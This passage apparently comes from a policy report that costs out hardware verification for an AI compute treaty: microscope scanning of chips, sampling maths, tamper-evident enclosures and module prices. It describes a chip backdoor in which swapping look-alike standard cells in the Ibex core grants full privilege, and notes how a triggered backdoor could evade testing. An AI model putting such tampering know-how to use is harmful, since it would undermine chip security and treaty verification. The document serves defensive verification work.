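| Replacements found, Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replacements, Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replacements found, Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replacements, Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

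Neither method is best everywhere. At 65 nm, inspectors would do better to use the older one, because the newer one misclassified bright specks in the images as vias. Many false alarms came from dust, which inspectors can rule out by looking at the same spot on a second chip. Using microscopes designed for chips in a clean room would also improve the detection rate, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

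Microscope time is the main expense. At these speeds, scanning the small security chip would take about 311 hours, or 13 days, and the link-speed chip about 3,740 hours, or more than five months. Laboratories rent out electron microscopes for a few hundred dollars an hour, but a treaty body that ran its own around the clock might pay $100 an hour, including staff. At that rate, scanning one small security chip would cost about $31,000 and one link-speed chip $374,000, tens of thousands of times more than the silicon in them. The analysis costs much less. Dorschel and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a laptop for the 28 nm images and two to four hours of an analyst's time.

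These prices are for scanning only the lowest layer, which would miss any change to the wiring above it. Scanning every layer might take five times as long, assuming the upper wires are larger and quicker to photograph. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can save time by spending more, either by stripping several copies of a chip down to different layers and scanning them all at once, or by using microscopes with many beams.

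### Why 28 nm is harder to check

Puschner and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had missed changes at 28 nm because the images were poor or because the cells look alike. This matters for cost, since a better microscope would fix only the first problem. Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 pictures of each cell to remove noise, then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. They scored each pair from 0 (identical via patterns) to 1 (nothing in common). The average score was 0.63 to 0.65 at the three older nodes but only 0.50 at 28 nm.

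The 28 nm library contained five cell pairs with a score of 0, the 90 and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs, so swapping them can reverse a decision without moving any wires.

To show what an attacker could do with this, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, the open processor core used in OpenTitan. Swapping three cells at 65 nm, or two at 28 nm, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest level of access, so any software could read the chip's secret keys. They didn't manufacture the altered chips. An ordinary test that tried to break the access rules would reveal this change. An attacker could avoid detection with a backdoor that stays off until it receives a signal, but that would need many more cells.

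Designers can fix this by telling their software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. Excluding these cells increased the area of a 28 nm design by 0.013%, which would add about $10,000 to the $78 million annual wafer bill for link-speed chips.

The ban doesn't help against changes to the transistors' chemistry, which this kind of scan can't show. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends layering several countermeasures, because no single one is enough, with the most effort on the chips where an attack would do the most damage. A treaty chip would clearly be one of the highest priorities. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* is more optimistic and argues that a verifiable supply chain is within reach, because existing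 and ongoing research already provides several of the pieces.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose someone has altered a share p of the chips. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that k chips are all clean is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. If inspectors want a probability c of picking at least one altered chip, they need:

**k = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

| Share of chips altered | Altered chips among 10 million | Chips to inspect for 95% confidence |
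|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 29 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of the fleet. To find a fault present in 0.1% of chips, they need to check about 2,590 chips from a batch of 10,000, 2,950 from a batch of 100,000 and 2,994 from a batch of 10 million.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half, as Puschner and colleagues did with replaced cells at 28 nm, they would need to scan about 5,990 chips instead of 2,995. Scanning more chips helps only if the misses are random. If the attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, inspectors will miss the change in every chip they scan.

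A change to the masks appears in every chip unless someone alters just one of the copies that a mask prints at once, so inspectors need a far smaller sample to detect it. A mask typically holds 16 copies of the small security chip or 4 of the link-speed chip. If each copy carries a visible number, inspectors can take one chip from each position. Scanning every layer of these chips with 50 microscopes would cost about $2.5 million and take about three weeks for the small security chip, and about $7.5 million and two months for the link-speed chip.

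Inspecting a few chips from each mask set isn't enough, because the factory could print a small share of its wafers from a second, secret set, or someone could swap chips during packaging. Catching that requires the larger random sample of 2,995 chips. Completely scanning even just the lowest layer of those chips would cost $93 million for the small security chip and $1.1 billion for the link-speed chip. Scanning the lowest layer of 320,000 small security chips a year would cost about $10 billion.

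Inspectors could save most of this by scanning only the most sensitive parts of each sampled chip, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If the key storage, the random number generator and the permanent start-up code fit into one square millimetre, scanning a sample of 2,995 chips costs $3.7 million at 65 nm or $11.2 million at 28 nm. But an attacker who knows this will change something else. If inspectors scanned a random square millimetre of each chip instead, they would find a small change in only one altered chip in 25, or one in 100 for the link-speed chip. They would then need 25 or 100 times as many chips, which cancels the saving. The rest of the chip would need other protection, such as sealing the masks and watching the factory. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up inspections of chip factories in less than a year.

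The next table combines one complete check of each mask set with partial scans of 2,995 chips from each separately trusted batch. A batch here means chips that inspectors have watched continuously and mixed before choosing the sample. If they lose sight of the masks or the chips, they have to start a new batch.

| Arrangement | Mask sets | Batches a year | Small security chip | Link-speed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
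| One factory, one batch a year | 1 | 1 | $6 million | $19 million |
| One factory, one batch a quarter | 1 | 4 | $17 million | $52 million |
| Two factories, one batch a quarter from each | 2 | 8 | $35 million | $105 million |
| One factory, one batch a week | 1 | 52 | $196 million | $590 million |

Making 20 million chips a year instead of 10 million would barely change any of these figures. Adding a factory doubles them, and poor custody between batches costs far more than that. Quarterly batches from one factory cost $1.74 per small security chip and $5.23 per link-speed chip in the first year, and slightly less after that if the masks stay the same.

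### From bare chip to finished module

Packaging the small security chip in a plain plastic casing with contacts around the edge might cost 50 cents, and testing it another 50 cents. The link-speed chip needs hundreds of contacts underneath and has to be tested at full speed, so $12 is a reasonable assumption for its packaging and testing combined. The packaging plant is also a good place to check for swapped chips, because an X-ray would show a die of the wrong size.

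The small chip then goes on a circuit board with a connector, a clock and a power supply, for perhaps $10. Petrie and Aarne describe several places where the board could plug in, including spare slots for storage drives and the removable card that manages some servers. The link-speed chip needs a more complex board with fast memory, which might cost $80.

A tap on an optical cable also needs a splitter for each direction and receivers to turn the light into electrical signals. Two 100-gigabit receivers at $100 each and $30 for the splitters bring the cost of the optical parts to $230, nearly 30 times that of the silicon in the link-speed chip.

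Either module is useless if the owner can secretly connect a different accelerator behind it, so the server needs a tamper-evident enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, or up to $3 million, which is negligible when spread over millions of units. One design, which needs no battery, derives the secret key from the measured electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements and destroys the key.

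Heat makes these enclosures harder to build than older ones for security chips. An accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must let air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that air can pass through but a straight probe can't, or a closed liquid loop that releases its heat at the enclosure's wall. They found only four products with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard, from IBM and Private Machines, and think that even the best current enclosures would probably not stop a state. A simpler system of seals and data centres' existing cameras might be enough to show tampering on a large scale. An enclosure around a server of eight accelerators might cost $200 ($25 per accelerator) if the manufacturer builds it in, or $400 ($50 per accelerator) if it is added to an existing server.

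An enclosure that seals a whole rack would be quicker to design, but technicians would have to open it more often. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues derive from Meta's training run, a server of eight accelerators would have a fault about every 260 days and a rack of 72 about every 29 days. If an inspector had to spend an hour on every fault, watching the repair and resealing the enclosure, at $100 an hour, this would cost about $18 per accelerator per year for any size of enclosure. The true figure should be lower, since technicians can fix many faults without opening the enclosure.

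### New servers and old ones

Modules are easy to fit while a server is being built. If a factory worker takes 15 minutes to fit eight modules in a server and costs $40 an hour, the labour comes to $1.25 per module. The server isn't running yet, so no computing time is lost.

In a working data centre, technicians have to move the server's jobs elsewhere, shut it down, open it, fit the modules and the enclosure, and test everything. If one technician and one inspector each spend two hours on this at $100 an hour, the labour costs $50 per accelerator. If the server is off for four hours and an hour of accelerator time is worth $2.50, the downtime adds $10 per accelerator. Connecting the fibres of a link-speed module takes perhaps five more minutes, which adds $8, in a new or an old server.

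For 20 million accelerators, or 2.5 million servers, the retrofit would take 10 million hours of work. Finishing in two years would require about 2,900 people working full-time, half of them inspectors. The downtime would cost $200 million if technicians worked through each site server by server, but $8.4 billion if owners had to shut down whole sites for a week. The governments should therefore let owners combine the work with planned maintenance. Liquid-cooled racks would probably take longer than the four hours per server assumed here, because technicians may have to drain them first.

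Building the security hardware into the accelerator would avoid most of this work, but only for future models. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development.

### What one module costs

The table spreads all design, certification and mask costs over the first 10 million chips. It assumes that one commercial foundry supplies the chips in quarterly batches and that the small security chip uses an open design.

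| Cost per module | Small, new server | Small, retrofit | Link-speed, new server | Link-speed, retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks and silicon | $1 | $1 | $8 | $8 |
| Design and certification | $2 | $2 | $6 | $6 |
| Taking sample chips apart | $2 | $2 | $5 | $5 |
| Packaging and testing | $1 | $1 | $12 | $12 |
| Circuit board and other parts | $10 | $10 | $80 | $80 |
| Optical parts | none | none | $230 | $230 |
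| Tamper-evident enclosure | $25 | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Installation labour | $1 | $50 | $10 | $58 |
| Downtime | none | $10 | none | $10 |
| Total | $42 | $126 | $376 | $459 |

Silicon makes up only 2–3% of the cost of either module in a new server. Most of the larger entries are assumptions, so the totals could easily be half or twice as high, but no plausible change would make silicon a large share. The totals exclude running costs. A link-speed module drawing 20 watts, for example, would use about $14 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

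Retrofitting adds about $84 to the cost of each module, or $1.7 billion for 20 million accelerators. The whole retrofit would cost about $2.5 billion with small modules or $9.2 billion with link-speed modules.

The most effective way to make the link-speed module cheaper would be to put the chip on a network card that the owner has to buy anyway, as Petrie and Aarne propose. The card already receives the data, so the module wouldn't need its own splitters and receivers. This would bring the module's cost in a new server below $150, before the card maker's mark-up.
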